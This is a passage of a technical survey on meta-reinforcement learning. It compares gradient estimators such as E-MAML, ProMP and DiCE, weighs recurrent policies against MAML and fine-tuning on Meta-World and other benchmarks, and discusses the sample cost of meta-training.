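Stadie and colleagues designed Krazy World so that an agent must investigate each new world before it can score well. Krazy World has eight kinds of tile, including locks that need keys, teleporters, and tiles that restore energy. A new task can change the tile colours and what the controls do, and the agent sees only the 3×3 grid of squares around it. For reference, a standard Q-learning algorithm trained for 5 million steps on each test world averaged 1.2 points, people averaged 2.7, and a random agent scored about 0.05.

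E-MAML improved fastest during the first 10 million steps of meta-training. E-RL², the version of RL² that ignores rewards from the exploratory episodes, overtook it at about 14 million steps and levelled off by 25 million. MAML eventually came close to E-MAML's score, so the correction mainly sped up training. E-MAML also visited the largest share of tile types at test time, which fits the idea that it explores more.

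Each learning curve averaged 64 repetitions with randomly drawn hyperparameters, so the results don't depend on one lucky setting. Comparisons between the two families are less fair because MAML and E-MAML adapted with one gradient step, while the recurrent agents had three exploratory episodes before scoring began.

The second test used 20×20 mazes with a penalty for hitting walls. Both recurrent methods outperformed both gradient-based ones, and Stadie and colleagues attribute this to memory. E-RL² solved many of the mazes, RL² and E-MAML solved them only sporadically, and MAML typically learned only to avoid the walls.

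### ProMP's objection to E-MAML

In *ProMP*, Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018) agree that the starting policy should get credit for the data it collects, but argue that E-MAML assigns this credit poorly. Suppose one rollout out of 20 reaches the goal, and the update from it solves the task. E-MAML weights all 20 rollouts by the same return after the update, so it reinforces the 19 failures as strongly as the success, and the difference between them emerges only after averaging over many batches.

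Their alternative follows from MAML's original objective, in which the inner step uses the exact policy gradient instead of an estimate from $N$ rollouts. Its gradient credits each rollout according to how well its own contribution to the update lines up with the direction that improves the adapted policy. Tang later showed how this relates to the sampling correction. If $V$ is roughly linear over the range of likely updates, then on average

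$$V(\phi)\sum_i u_i \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i R_i\,\big(u_i^\top \nabla V(\phi)\big)\,u_i$$

On the right, a rollout with no reward gets no credit, and an average replaces the sum. The result is the linearised estimate in the table above. Tang proved that it has a bias of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ and that the inner rollouts' contribution to its variance shrinks as $1/N$.

The approximation fails when the inner step is large. In the two-armed bandit with $\alpha = 20$, one successful pull makes the agent almost certain to choose the good arm. The gradient at the adapted weights, $\nabla V(\phi)$, is then close to zero, so the successful pull gets almost no credit even though it solved the task. The next table gives the average of each estimate at both step sizes.

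| | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, with the full correction | −0.055 | −0.100 |
| Original implementation | −0.031 | −0.052 |
| Linearised correction | −0.059 | −0.051 |

### DiCE and the low-variance curvature estimator

Before ProMP, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, had already built a general tool for the missing derivatives. DiCE multiplies each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but whose derivative contains the effect of $\theta$ on the sampling. For an episode, the objective is

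$$J^{\mathrm{DiCE}} = \sum_t \Big(\prod_{t' \le t} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})}{\bot\,\pi_\theta(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})}\Big)\, r_t$$

where $\bot$ tells the software to treat what follows as a constant. Differentiating this twice gives an unbiased estimate of the Hessian of the expected return. The Hessian contains the $u_i u_i^\top$ terms of the linearised correction, which the original implementation leaves out.

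DiCE's drawback is the product, which links every reward to all the actions before it and makes the Hessian estimate noisy. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) adds a value estimate to reduce the noise. Rothfuss and colleagues instead drop the product. Their low-variance curvature (LVC) estimator uses one factor per action, multiplied by the rewards that follow it:

$$J^{\mathrm{LVC}} = \sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\bot\,\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)} \sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}$$

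The first derivative is still correct, but the second derivative omits the terms that describe how an action's future value changes as the policy changes. Under certain conditions these terms vanish near a local optimum, so the resulting bias should matter less late in training.

ProMP combines LVC with a version of PPO's clipped objective for the outer loop. A penalty keeps the starting policy close to the one that collected the data, which lets the outer loop take several steps on the same rollouts.

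### How the estimators compared

Rothfuss and colleagues tested ProMP on six simulated-robot problems, with at least three seeds each. A cheetah and a walker had to run forwards or backwards, an ant and a humanoid had to run in different directions, and a hopper and another walker had to adapt to changed physical properties. ProMP learned faster and reached higher returns than MAML and E-MAML on all six.

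That comparison changes the outer-loop algorithm as well as the estimator, since MAML and E-MAML used TRPO. In a second experiment, Rothfuss and colleagues used the same plain policy-gradient outer loop for every estimator. LVC again did best, DiCE learned slowly, and MAML and E-MAML performed about equally. In the three environments where they measured it, the standard deviation of DiCE's meta-gradient was on average 60% higher than LVC's. LVC was sometimes unstable on the cheetah with this outer loop, and ProMP's limits on policy changes seem to have prevented the instability.

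They also tested exploration directly. An agent had to find which corner of a square gave a reward, with three inner steps to adapt and no reward until it got close. The original MAML did not learn a useful search. E-MAML took long random paths, and its adapted policy narrowly missed the target. With LVC, the starting policy visited all four corners, and the adapted policy went to the right one.

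*Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Tang, Kozuno and colleagues, 2021) repeated the robot comparison using Rothfuss and colleagues' code. ProMP again beat MAML, and DiCE generally did worst even with a value estimate to reduce its noise. First-order MAML was usually worse than full MAML, so the near-tie between them in image classification doesn't carry over to these problems. Tang and colleagues also tried a second-order estimator that restores the terms LVC drops. In small random MDPs, LVC was more accurate with few samples, and the new estimator was more accurate with many. On the robots, the new estimator improved results only marginally, which suggests noise was a bigger problem than LVC's bias.

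### What "unbiased" refers to

Tang showed that MAML and E-MAML optimise different objectives, contrary to what Rothfuss and colleagues had written. MAML's original objective is the return after an exact policy-gradient step, while E-MAML's is the average return after a step estimated from $N$ rollouts. A real agent can take only the estimated step. The gradients of the two objectives differ by an amount that shrinks as $1/N$, so the distinction matters most when the agent adapts from few rollouts.

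Vuorio and colleagues proved that putting an estimate of the expected Hessian into the meta-gradient, as DiCE does, adds bias, because the agent's actual update is a fixed function of its rollouts and ordinary differentiation already handles it correctly. Tang's result shows that DiCE's extra terms can still help because they substitute for the missing sampling correction. If the estimator already contains the full correction, adding these terms counts the same effect twice.

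Vuorio and colleagues tested the estimators on a bandit in which the outer loop learned two learning rates, one for early and one for late updates. Only the estimator with the full correction settled at the same local optimum as a numerically computed gradient, while the original estimator and DiCE drifted away from it. But over a whole run of updates, the variance of the full correction was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the simplest estimator. In a grid world, the full correction improved performance when gradients went back through only a few updates, but made learning very slow when they went back through many.

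In *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) studied the same trade-off for MAML's original objective. Even a perfect Hessian leaves some bias, because the adapted weights $\phi$ are noisy and the average of $\nabla V(\phi)$ differs from $\nabla V$ at the average $\phi$. In small MDPs, they replaced each sampled quantity in turn with its exact value. With LVC and few rollouts, an exact inner step improved the meta-gradient estimate about as much as an exact Hessian did. With the original implementation, only an exact Hessian brought the estimate close to the true meta-gradient. Their bounds on both kinds of bias grow with the number of inner steps, which is a reason to use few.

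Reusing the same rollouts for the update and the Hessian adds a further bias, because the errors in the two estimates are correlated. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) avoids this by collecting a separate batch for the Hessian, which requires extra interaction with the environment. In 2019, Hao Liu, Richard Socher and Caiming Xiong proposed Taming MAML, which subtracts baselines from the Hessian estimate to reduce its noise. They presented the method as unbiased, but Tang and colleagues showed that its baselines also bias the estimate.

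Convergence theory doesn't settle the choice. *On the Convergence Theory of Debiased Model-Agnostic Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that SG-MRL, an unbiased method for sampled updates, reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero. Tang calculated that the outer step size would have to shrink as $1/N^4$ for that guarantee to give the same error as his biased method. Both results are worst-case bounds, and a point with a small gradient may still be a poor policy.

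### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid differentiating the inner step at all. They add random noise $\epsilon$ to the starting weights, let the agent collect data and adapt, and measure the return $J$ that follows. Averaged over many perturbations of size $\sigma$, this gives the gradient of a smoothed objective:

$$\nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[J(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

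Each perturbed policy collects its own rollouts, so the estimate includes the sampling effect without a separate term. The inner loop can also contain steps that have no derivative. *ES-MAML* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports results competitive with policy-gradient versions of MAML, often with better adaptation from fewer queries. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) describes two variants that keep the chain rule. One estimates the gradients and the Hessian from perturbations, and the other omits the Hessian, as first-order MAML does.

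Evolution strategies need more samples as the number of weights grows, so they suit small policies better than large ones. They become more attractive as the inner loop gets longer, because their variance grows more slowly with the number of updates than that of the full correction. Vuorio and colleagues saw this advantage in their bandit experiment, but in the grid world evolution strategies learned quickly and then drifted away from the good solution.

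### Choosing and checking an estimator

For one or a few small inner steps on a few dozen rollouts, LVC with ProMP's outer loop has the best experimental support. The original implementation is a reasonable baseline when rewards are frequent and exploration matters little. The full correction is worth trying when the agent adapts from very few rollouts or takes large steps, because the linear approximation is least reliable there. The correction needs many outer rollouts and a baseline estimated from separate data. Giving it a weight below 1 can reduce noise but adds some bias. Evolution strategies are mainly an option for small policies or inner loops that can't be differentiated.

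Errors in this code are hard to notice, because a wrong meta-gradient can still improve the policy. The two-armed bandit makes a quick test. With $q = 1-p$ and $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, its exact objective is

$$J(\theta) = pq + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p\,s(\theta + \alpha q) + q\,s(\alpha p - \theta)\,\big]$$

Evaluating this at two nearby values of $\theta$ around 1.386, where $p = 0.8$, gives the true gradient. The average of many sampled estimates should match the corresponding row of the bandit table, and their spread shows how many tasks and rollouts a batch needs. For a problem without a formula, simulation allows the same comparison, but the agent must collect new rollouts at each value of $\theta$, because reusing the old ones hides the sampling effect and makes an estimator without the correction look right.

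DiCE and LVC can't be distinguished on the bandit, because its episodes have only one step. To compare them, Tang and colleagues used random MDPs with ten states and five actions, which are small enough for an exact Hessian. Foerster and colleagues give a still simpler check for code that computes second derivatives. Let $x$ be 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be $1-\theta$ if $x = 1$ and $1+\theta$ if $x = 0$. The second derivative of the expected value of $f$ is −4 at every $\theta$, so DiCE's estimates should average −4. The usual surrogate loss is a stand-in objective with the right first derivative. Differentiating it twice gives an average that depends on $\theta$, such as −5.5 at $\theta = 0.2$. Building a second surrogate loss from the first gradient estimate and differentiating that gives an average of −2.

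## Comparing recurrent policies, MAML and plain fine-tuning

When new tasks resemble the training tasks and rewards are frequent, recurrent policies adapt in far fewer episodes than MAML. On unfamiliar kinds of task, neither method is reliably better if the agent gets only a few episodes. Given millions of steps, MAML usually learns the new task, while a recurrent policy with fixed weights does not. In several tests, the simpler approach of training one ordinary policy on all the training tasks together and then fine-tuning it on the new one worked as well as either method. Many published comparisons use conditions that favor one method, so those conditions matter as much as the scores.

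### What a fair comparison holds equal

The agents should train on the same tasks and be tested on the same held-out tasks, with the same observations and rewards. They should also take the same number of environment steps in meta-training. Counting outer-loop updates instead understates how much experience MAML uses, because each of its updates uses rollouts from both before and after the inner step.

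During adaptation, RL² can change its behaviour after every step, while MAML has to finish a batch of episodes first. A graph of return against gradient steps therefore leaves out most of the experience MAML needs to adapt, so environment steps are a better measure.

The comparison must also state whether exploration episodes count toward the score. In Finn and colleagues' navigation problem, MAML's average return rose from −40.41 to −3.33 after two gradient steps, each based on 40 rollouts. MAML therefore scores −3.33 if only the adapted policy counts, but about −21.5 if the score is the average over the first 100 episodes, because the agent spends 40 of them with its starting policy and another 40 after one step.

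Tuning effort is harder to equalise. A reasonable rule is to try the same number of hyperparameter settings for every method, as Beck and colleagues did in their tests of recurrent hypernetworks.

### RL² against MAML on MAML's own problems

In his doctoral thesis, *Meta Learning for Control*, Duan (2017) ran RL² on all five of MAML's original navigation and running problems, using PPO instead of the original TRPO in the outer loop. RL² needed one rollout to adapt, while MAML could need 40 or more, and RL² also reached higher final returns. Duan and colleagues report on their project page that RL² significantly outperformed MAML on every problem.

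Recurrent policies adapt faster than MAML here because they can use each reward as it arrives. When the cheetah must find out which way to run, its speed and a single reward are enough to determine the direction. On the plane, each reward gives the distance to the goal, so rewards at three points that don't lie on one line determine the goal's position. A network that receives its rewards as inputs can therefore identify the task within a few steps, whereas MAML must collect at least 4,000 time steps on the robot problems before it adapts. Duan concluded that the problems were somewhat simplistic, because RL² could perform optimally almost from the start of its first rollout.

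The difference in final return is weaker evidence. Duan used the same environments but copied MAML's scores from the original paper, so the two methods weren't trained or tuned under matched conditions. He suggests that MAML may need more adaptation steps or more meta-training, or that its policy may become too predictable too early and stop exploring. Either of the first two would be a fault in the comparison that more steps or training could fix.

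### Meta-World and new kinds of task

A cheetah that runs at a new speed still uses a familiar skill. To test whether agents can learn new skills, Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, built 50 kinds of task for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. Three of their tests are for meta-RL:

| Test | Meta-training | Meta-testing |
|---|---|---|
| ML1 | One skill, with 50 object and goal positions | The same skill, with 50 new positions |
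| ML10 | 10 skills, with varied positions | 5 new skills |
| ML45 | 45 skills, with varied positions | 5 new skills |

The agent isn't told which skill it needs. It usually succeeds if it brings an object close enough to its target, for example within 5 cm. In a 2021 revision of the paper, RL² did best on ML1. The other two tests gave these average success rates over ten seeds:

| | ML10, training skills | ML10, new skills | ML45, training skills | ML45, new skills |
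|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

The paper's text reverses the order of MAML and RL² on ML10's new skills, but its table and chart agree on the figures above. RL² learned the training skills far better than MAML but had little or no advantage on new ones. MAML's scores fell less between training and testing, but this doesn't show that it generalised better, because it had learned less during training.

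These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Each is the highest success rate an agent reached during training, so lucky measurements inflate it. If a method's true success rate is 30% and each measurement has an independent random error of about 5 points, the best of 100 measurements will average more than 42%.

The benchmark's rewards also changed without clear documentation. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that researchers had compared scores from two incompatible versions, V1 and V2. For successfully picking up and placing an object, V1 gives about 1,200 points per step and V2 gives 10. The choice of version could affect results more than the choice of algorithm. PaCo, a multi-task method that doesn't use meta-learning, solved 26.2% of a ten-skill set with V1 rewards and 73.6% with V2 rewards.

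McLean and colleagues then ran MAML and RL² on both versions, with ten seeds and ten adaptation episodes before scoring. With V2 rewards, they found no statistical difference between the two methods on the new skills of ML10 or ML45. With V1 rewards, RL²'s performance dropped sharply, but MAML's did not. They think this is because RL² receives raw rewards as inputs, and very large values make its network hard to train. MAML uses rewards only to calculate its updates, and the value estimate in these experiments kept those calculations on a moderate scale. This suggests that normalising the reward input would help when training RL².

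MAML's success on new skills was about the same whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 skills. McLean and colleagues argue that future benchmarks need something between ML1, where only positions vary, and ML10, where the agent trains on a handful of very different skills and is tested on five others.

### Why recent Meta-World scores disagree

Results since then range from near zero to more than 50% on new skills, and much of the spread comes from differences in the tests. You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, used V2 rewards and ten seeds. Their own method, GLiBRL, infers the task with an exact Bayesian calculation and had the highest overall success on both ML10 and ML45. But when they ranked the methods on each ML10 skill separately, MAML had the best average rank, 2.25 against 2.50 for GLiBRL.

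*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025), however, reports a final success rate of only 13.2% for MAML on the new skills, less than half its score in the original table. Part of the gap arises because the older score is a maximum. Success also varied widely between skills. The agent closed doors 42% of the time after learning to open them, and swept objects into a target 20% of the time after learning a similar sweeping task. It opened drawers only 4% of the time and never managed to pull a lever or place an object on a shelf. Success on new skills rose early in meta-training, but later training favoured the familiar ones, so a researcher should save intermediate versions and use separate validation skills to choose between them.

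*METTA* reports success above 50% on the new skills of both ML10 and ML45, well ahead of RL². Its agents could see the goal's coordinates, which the Meta-World+ protocol hides, so they mainly had to recognise the skill. Switching off the memory's updates within each episode hardly changed performance on ML10, but it greatly reduced first-episode success on a pushing task with a hidden goal. The rival methods also ran with the default settings from their published code, which may not have suited these tests.

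The name ML10 doesn't always refer to the same test. In *MATE* (2026), it refers to an environment that draws one of ten skills afresh in every episode, so an agent can't use experience from one episode to identify the task in the next. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 56.8% on ML10's new skills and 37.5% on ML45's. Its agent learned by imitation and was fine-tuned on a few examples, so these figures can't be compared with scores for agents that have to discover what earns a reward.

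At least some recent methods still do not solve the hardest version of the problem, which is adapting to new skills. The agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept improving on ML45's training skills over 25 episodes, although its training trials had only two episodes. On the five new skills, its success stayed near zero at every exploration setting.

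### Two theoretical arguments for MAML

The belief that MAML generalises better outside the training distribution draws on two theoretical properties, universality and consistency. Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine proved universality in 2017, showing that a deep enough network with suitable starting weights can approximate any learning algorithm by taking a single gradient step. *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning* (Gao and Sener, 2020) cites this result when describing how much MAML can represent.

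The proof that MAML can represent any learning algorithm concerns supervised learning, and it requires the gradient to preserve the information in the training data. A policy gradient often loses that information. Suppose two tasks have different dynamics and the agent has not yet found a reward in either. Both gradients are zero, so MAML ends up with the same policy in both tasks, whatever its starting weights. A recurrent policy can use the states it has seen to tell the tasks apart. Large enough recurrent networks can also represent any learning algorithm, so universality gives MAML no advantage over them, and it does not guarantee that meta-training will find the right weights.

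Consistency matters more for unfamiliar tasks. A consistent method will find the best solution to any task if it gets enough data. Researchers usually count MAML as consistent because its inner loop is gradient descent, although gradient descent in deep RL is not generally guaranteed to find the best solution. RL² is inconsistent because more data won't necessarily correct how its fixed weights respond to an unfamiliar task.

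Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether this property matters in practice. They trained agents on one set of tasks, let them adapt to a task outside it, and compared the result with training from scratch for the same number of steps:

$$c = \frac{R_{\text{adapted}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

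Here $R$ is a return. A score of 1 means the meta-trained agent did as well as an agent trained from scratch, and 0 means it did no better than an untrained one. In the navigation problems, the goals lay on one quarter of a circle in training and on another in testing. The cheetah had to switch from one range of target speeds to another, or from matching a speed to running as fast as possible in one direction. In the hardest test, agents trained on the cheetah had to control the ant, or vice versa.

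| Average score | Navigation | Navigation, sparse reward | Cheetah, new speeds | Cheetah, speed to direction | Between cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², continued training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, continued training | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With dense rewards, MAML came close to training from scratch, while RL² with fixed weights mostly failed. Xiong and colleagues removed much of RL²'s disadvantage by continuing to update its weights on the new task. VariBAD, updated the same way, matched or beat MAML on four of the five problems. A user can therefore add consistency to a recurrent policy after meta-training.

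These results are weak evidence about fast adaptation because the agents had between 2 and 10 million steps in each new task. A score near 1 shows that meta-training did no lasting harm, but the agent may have learned no faster than one that started from scratch. In navigation with dense rewards, the recurrent methods with continued training usually learned more slowly than they did from scratch. On the cheetah, meta-training tended to save time only when the new speed was closer to the training speeds than to standing still. For example, an agent trained at speeds of 1 to 2 would have a head start on 2 to 3, but not on running backwards at 1 to 2. The experiments used three seeds. Each score compares a method with its own version trained from scratch, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a higher return.

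Continued training also requires someone to decide when a task is unfamiliar enough to need it, and on familiar tasks the updates sometimes made performance dip. If the agent will face many tasks from the new distribution, another option is to resume meta-training on that distribution. When Xiong and colleagues did this, RL² scored higher than MAML on four of the five problems, including 0.71 against −0.02 on sparse navigation.

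### How a gradient method runs out of data

MAML scored zero on sparse navigation because its gradients stayed at exactly zero throughout adaptation, even with 5 million steps available. Meta-training had taught the policy to explore only where the training goals were, so it never found a reward anywhere else.

For example, suppose an untrained agent leaves the centre of the circle in a random direction and finds the goal if it heads within 20 degrees of it. It will succeed in 11% of episodes. Now suppose meta-training makes its direction follow a normal distribution around the old goals, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. To find a goal on the opposite side, the agent must deviate by at least eight standard deviations, which happens less than once in a trillion episodes. The policy could still represent the solution, but in practice it will never collect the data needed to learn it.

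The recurrent methods did better with continued training because parts of their networks changed even without a reward. VariBAD's task-inference network and value estimate both adjusted to the new experience. Xiong and colleagues think that these changes disturbed the policy enough to make the agent wander, sometimes to the goal. This exploration was accidental, so it didn't work reliably.

Frequent rewards remove this obstacle, but adaptation can still take too many steps. In the earlier quadratic example of MAML, each inner step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha c$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $c$ the curvature. Meta-training can arrange the weights so that $\alpha c$ is close to 1 for the changes that training tasks require, but a new task may require a change for which $\alpha c$ is only 0.1. Removing 95% of the error then takes 29 inner steps, since $0.9^{29} \approx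 0.05$. With 20 rollouts of 200 time steps per inner step, this requires 116,000 time steps, even without noise in the gradient. An agent with ten adaptation episodes can't collect that much data, which may be why MAML's theoretical advantage doesn't appear on Meta-World's new skills.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning without meta-learning

If the agent can train extensively on a new task, meta-training may be unnecessary. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, compared meta-training with joint (multi-task) pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the new task. Their gradient-based meta-learning method was Reptile, a simpler relative of first-order MAML. Reptile takes several ordinary gradient steps on one task, then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result. All the agents learned from images.

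Coinrun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, was the easiest benchmark. Agents trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels for 100 million steps, then had 2 million steps on each of 20 new levels. Fine-tuning the multi-task policy gave the fastest learning and the best final scores in every case. Reptile improved on the new levels but did worse than fine-tuning, and RL² didn't improve at all.

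The second benchmark, RLBench, gives a simulated robot arm sparse rewards for tasks such as picking up a cup. In each of five splits, agents trained on ten tasks and adapted to an eleventh. Agents trained with multi-task pretraining and with Reptile performed about equally, and both learned much faster than an agent trained from scratch. The PEARL agent started at a similar level but didn't improve. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the training tasks looked so different that PEARL never had to learn to infer the task from experience.

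The agents trained on up to ten Atari games and then had 100,000 steps on each of five new ones. Results varied widely between games, and training from scratch was competitive with every form of pretraining. Because the games have so little in common, this result is better evidence of the limits of transfer than of which method transfers best.

The study is strong evidence for including fine-tuning as a baseline, but weaker evidence against meta-RL. Mandi and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can identify from a single observation, which removes the main reason to explore and remember. They didn't test MAML itself, and they tested RL² only on Coinrun, where its weights stayed fixed for 2 million steps while the other two methods kept training. Continuing RL²'s gradient updates would have made the comparison fairer at that budget.

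Later work supports using the two approaches for different purposes. DeepMind's AdA, the scaled-up version of RL², adapts within a few attempts to tasks whose hidden rules it must discover by experimenting, an ability that fine-tuning over millions of steps can't replace. *Neural Operators for Multi-Task Control and Adaptation* (2026) found a similar trade-off in learning from expert demonstrations. Meta-trained starting weights had a clear advantage with little data and few gradient steps, but as both increased, ordinary pretraining caught up and eventually reached the lowest error. The same reversal is plausible in RL, where gradients are noisier, but the paper didn't test it.

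Meta-RL and multi-task pretraining both need suitable training tasks. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) concludes that MAML, RL² and PEARL all rely on meta-training that covers the kinds of variation the robot will meet later. Multi-task pretraining has no explicit adaptation algorithm, but its designer still has to choose tasks that are varied enough and don't interfere with one another.

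### When MAML's inner steps are worth their cost

MAML and multi-task pretraining both produce starting weights, so comparing them isolates the value of the inner step during training. Gao and Sener gave both methods the same number of simulator steps in eight environments: two running problems with varying speeds, two with varying physical properties, and four Meta-World tests. At various points in meta-training, they applied up to five policy-gradient updates to each policy on new tasks. They ran the comparison once with PPO-based methods and once with TRPO-based ones.

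Joint training matched or outperformed MAML in most environments. MAML did better on the cheetah with varying speeds and on ML10, but only after enough meta-training and at least one update on the new task. On ML45, each method was ahead at different points in training. MAML generally did better with TRPO than with PPO. Gao and Sener suspect that TRPO's strict limit on policy changes helps because MAML's gradients are noisier.

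They explain the results as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Joint training optimises the wrong objective, the return before adaptation, so even perfect training may leave it with a poor starting point. MAML optimises the right objective but requires a harder calculation and uses half its samples on the inner step. In the worst-case bounds they cite, the number of samples needed to reduce the gradient to a size $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$ for joint training and $1/\epsilon^6$ for MAML. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore requires 16 times as many samples for joint training and 64 times as many for MAML.

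The inner step is worthwhile when the best starting point for adaptation differs greatly from the best single policy and the budget is large enough to find that starting point. The clearest case is the forwards-or-backwards problems, where joint training has nothing to improve. None of Gao and Sener's eight environments had this structure, which may have made joint training look better than it would on a wider selection. A first test that needs little compute is to train jointly, fine-tune on a few held-out tasks, and try MAML only if the first updates bring little improvement.

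### A first choice of method

The table gives a starting point for each combination of conditions. If the columns suggest different methods, the choice should usually be based on the adaptation budget, because an update that needs 20 episodes can't be done in a two-episode trial, however careful the meta-training.

| Method | Adaptation budget | Breadth of tasks | Rewards in the new task | Expected shift at test time |
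|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent policy with fixed weights | A few episodes | One family of tasks, or a very large and varied set | Frequent, or sparse if meta-training taught a useful search | Small |
| Recurrent policy with continued training | A few episodes on familiar tasks, up to millions of steps on others | As above | Frequent enough for the agent to find some | Moderate, if someone can detect it |
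| MAML | Tens to hundreds of episodes | Related tasks that need conflicting behaviour | Frequent | Small to moderate |
| Multi-task pretraining and fine-tuning | Hundreds of thousands of steps or more | Several kinds of task that the agent can recognise at once | Frequent, or sparse if the pretrained policy already reaches some | Moderate, such as new levels or related skills |
| RL from scratch | Often millions of steps | No training tasks needed | Frequent enough for an untrained agent to find some | Large, as between different Atari games |

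## Counting the samples and reusing old data

RL² and MAML can adapt to a new task in tens to thousands of steps, but meta-training takes millions or even billions. A claim of "sample efficiency" can refer to either number. Off-policy methods, which train repeatedly on stored experience, have cut the number of meta-training steps by a factor of at least 20 on some simulated robots. Fewer steps don't always mean less time, though, because a fast simulator can produce steps more quickly than the network can learn from them.

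### What the original experiments used

The training settings in the three original papers give upper limits on how much meta-training they used. For bandits, Duan and colleagues list up to 1,000 rounds with a batch size of 250,000. They don't state the unit, but rllab, the software they used, counts batch size in time steps, so the limit is 250 million steps.

In MAML's robot problems, Finn and colleagues collected 4,000 environment steps per task for the inner update, or up to 80 million over 500 rounds of 40 tasks. They don't report how many rollouts they collected after the update. If the number was the same, the total was up to 160 million steps.

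| | Meta-training, at most | Total steps | Steps in a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL², bandits | 1,000 rounds × 250,000 steps | 250 million | 10 to 500 |
| RL², random MDPs | 10,000 rounds × 250,000 steps | 2.5 billion | 100 to 1,000 |
| RL², mazes | 5,000 rounds × 50,000 steps | 250 million | up to 500 |
| LSTM agent, two-armed bandits | 20,000 trials × 100 pulls | 2 million | 100 |
| MAML, 2D navigation | 500 rounds × 20 tasks × 40 rollouts × 100 steps | 40 million | up to 4,000 per gradient step |
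| MAML, running robots | 500 rounds × 40 tasks × 40 rollouts × 200 steps | 160 million | 4,000 per gradient step |

The ant direction problem used twice as many rollouts, which doubles both figures in the last row. For the recurrent agents, the last column gives the length of a whole trial.

These totals are upper bounds on the data the researchers collected, and the agents may have stopped improving much earlier. The totals also exclude tuning. Wang and colleagues used 200 million pulls to search over 100 settings for their two-armed bandits, although each agent trained on only 2 million. By contrast, the planning algorithms compared with RL² on random MDPs needed no meta-training, because their designers gave them the correct prior.

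### When meta-training pays for itself

Meta-RL uses fewer environment steps overall once the number of new tasks exceeds $M/(s-a)$, where $M$ is the number of steps used for meta-training, $s$ the number needed to learn a task from scratch and $a$ the number needed to adapt to it after meta-training. With $M$ = 160 million, $s$ = 2 million and $a$ = 8,000, the break-even point is about 80 new tasks. The value of $s$ is invented for illustration, while $M$ and $a$ match the estimate for MAML's running robots with two gradient steps.

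Faster adaptation barely changes the break-even point. If $a$ fell from 8,000 to 400, it would still be about 80 tasks, whereas halving $M$ would halve it. Fast adaptation matters more when real steps are harder to collect than simulated ones, as they are for the robot cook. If each real step counts as much as $w$ simulated ones, the break-even point falls to $M/(w(s-a))$. At $w = 100$, meta-training breaks even on the first task.

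The formula assumes that both agents end up performing equally well. It also compares meta-RL with learning from scratch, which may not be the best alternative. Suppose ordinary multi-task pretraining takes 100 million steps and fine-tuning takes another 100,000 per task. Meta-RL then takes 60 million more steps at the start and saves 92,000 steps per task, so it uses fewer steps in total only after about 650 tasks.

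### Why on-policy training is expensive

A policy gradient needs data from the current policy, so the agent discards its old trials after an update and collects new ones. PPO and ProMP make several updates from each batch before discarding it, while TRPO makes one.

In principle, the agent could keep old trials and weight each one by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This weight is the product of one such ratio per action. If the new policy is 5% more likely to choose each action in a 400-step trial, the weight is $1.05^{400}$, or about 300 million, so a few trials would dominate the average.

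Off-policy methods avoid this product by learning an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. They train it towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The target needs only one stored transition $(s, a, r, s')$. It doesn't matter which policy chose $a$, because the current policy supplies the action that follows. The agent can therefore keep its transitions in a replay buffer and train on each of them many times. Two widely used algorithms of this kind are TD3, which uses the lower of two value estimates to avoid overestimation, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

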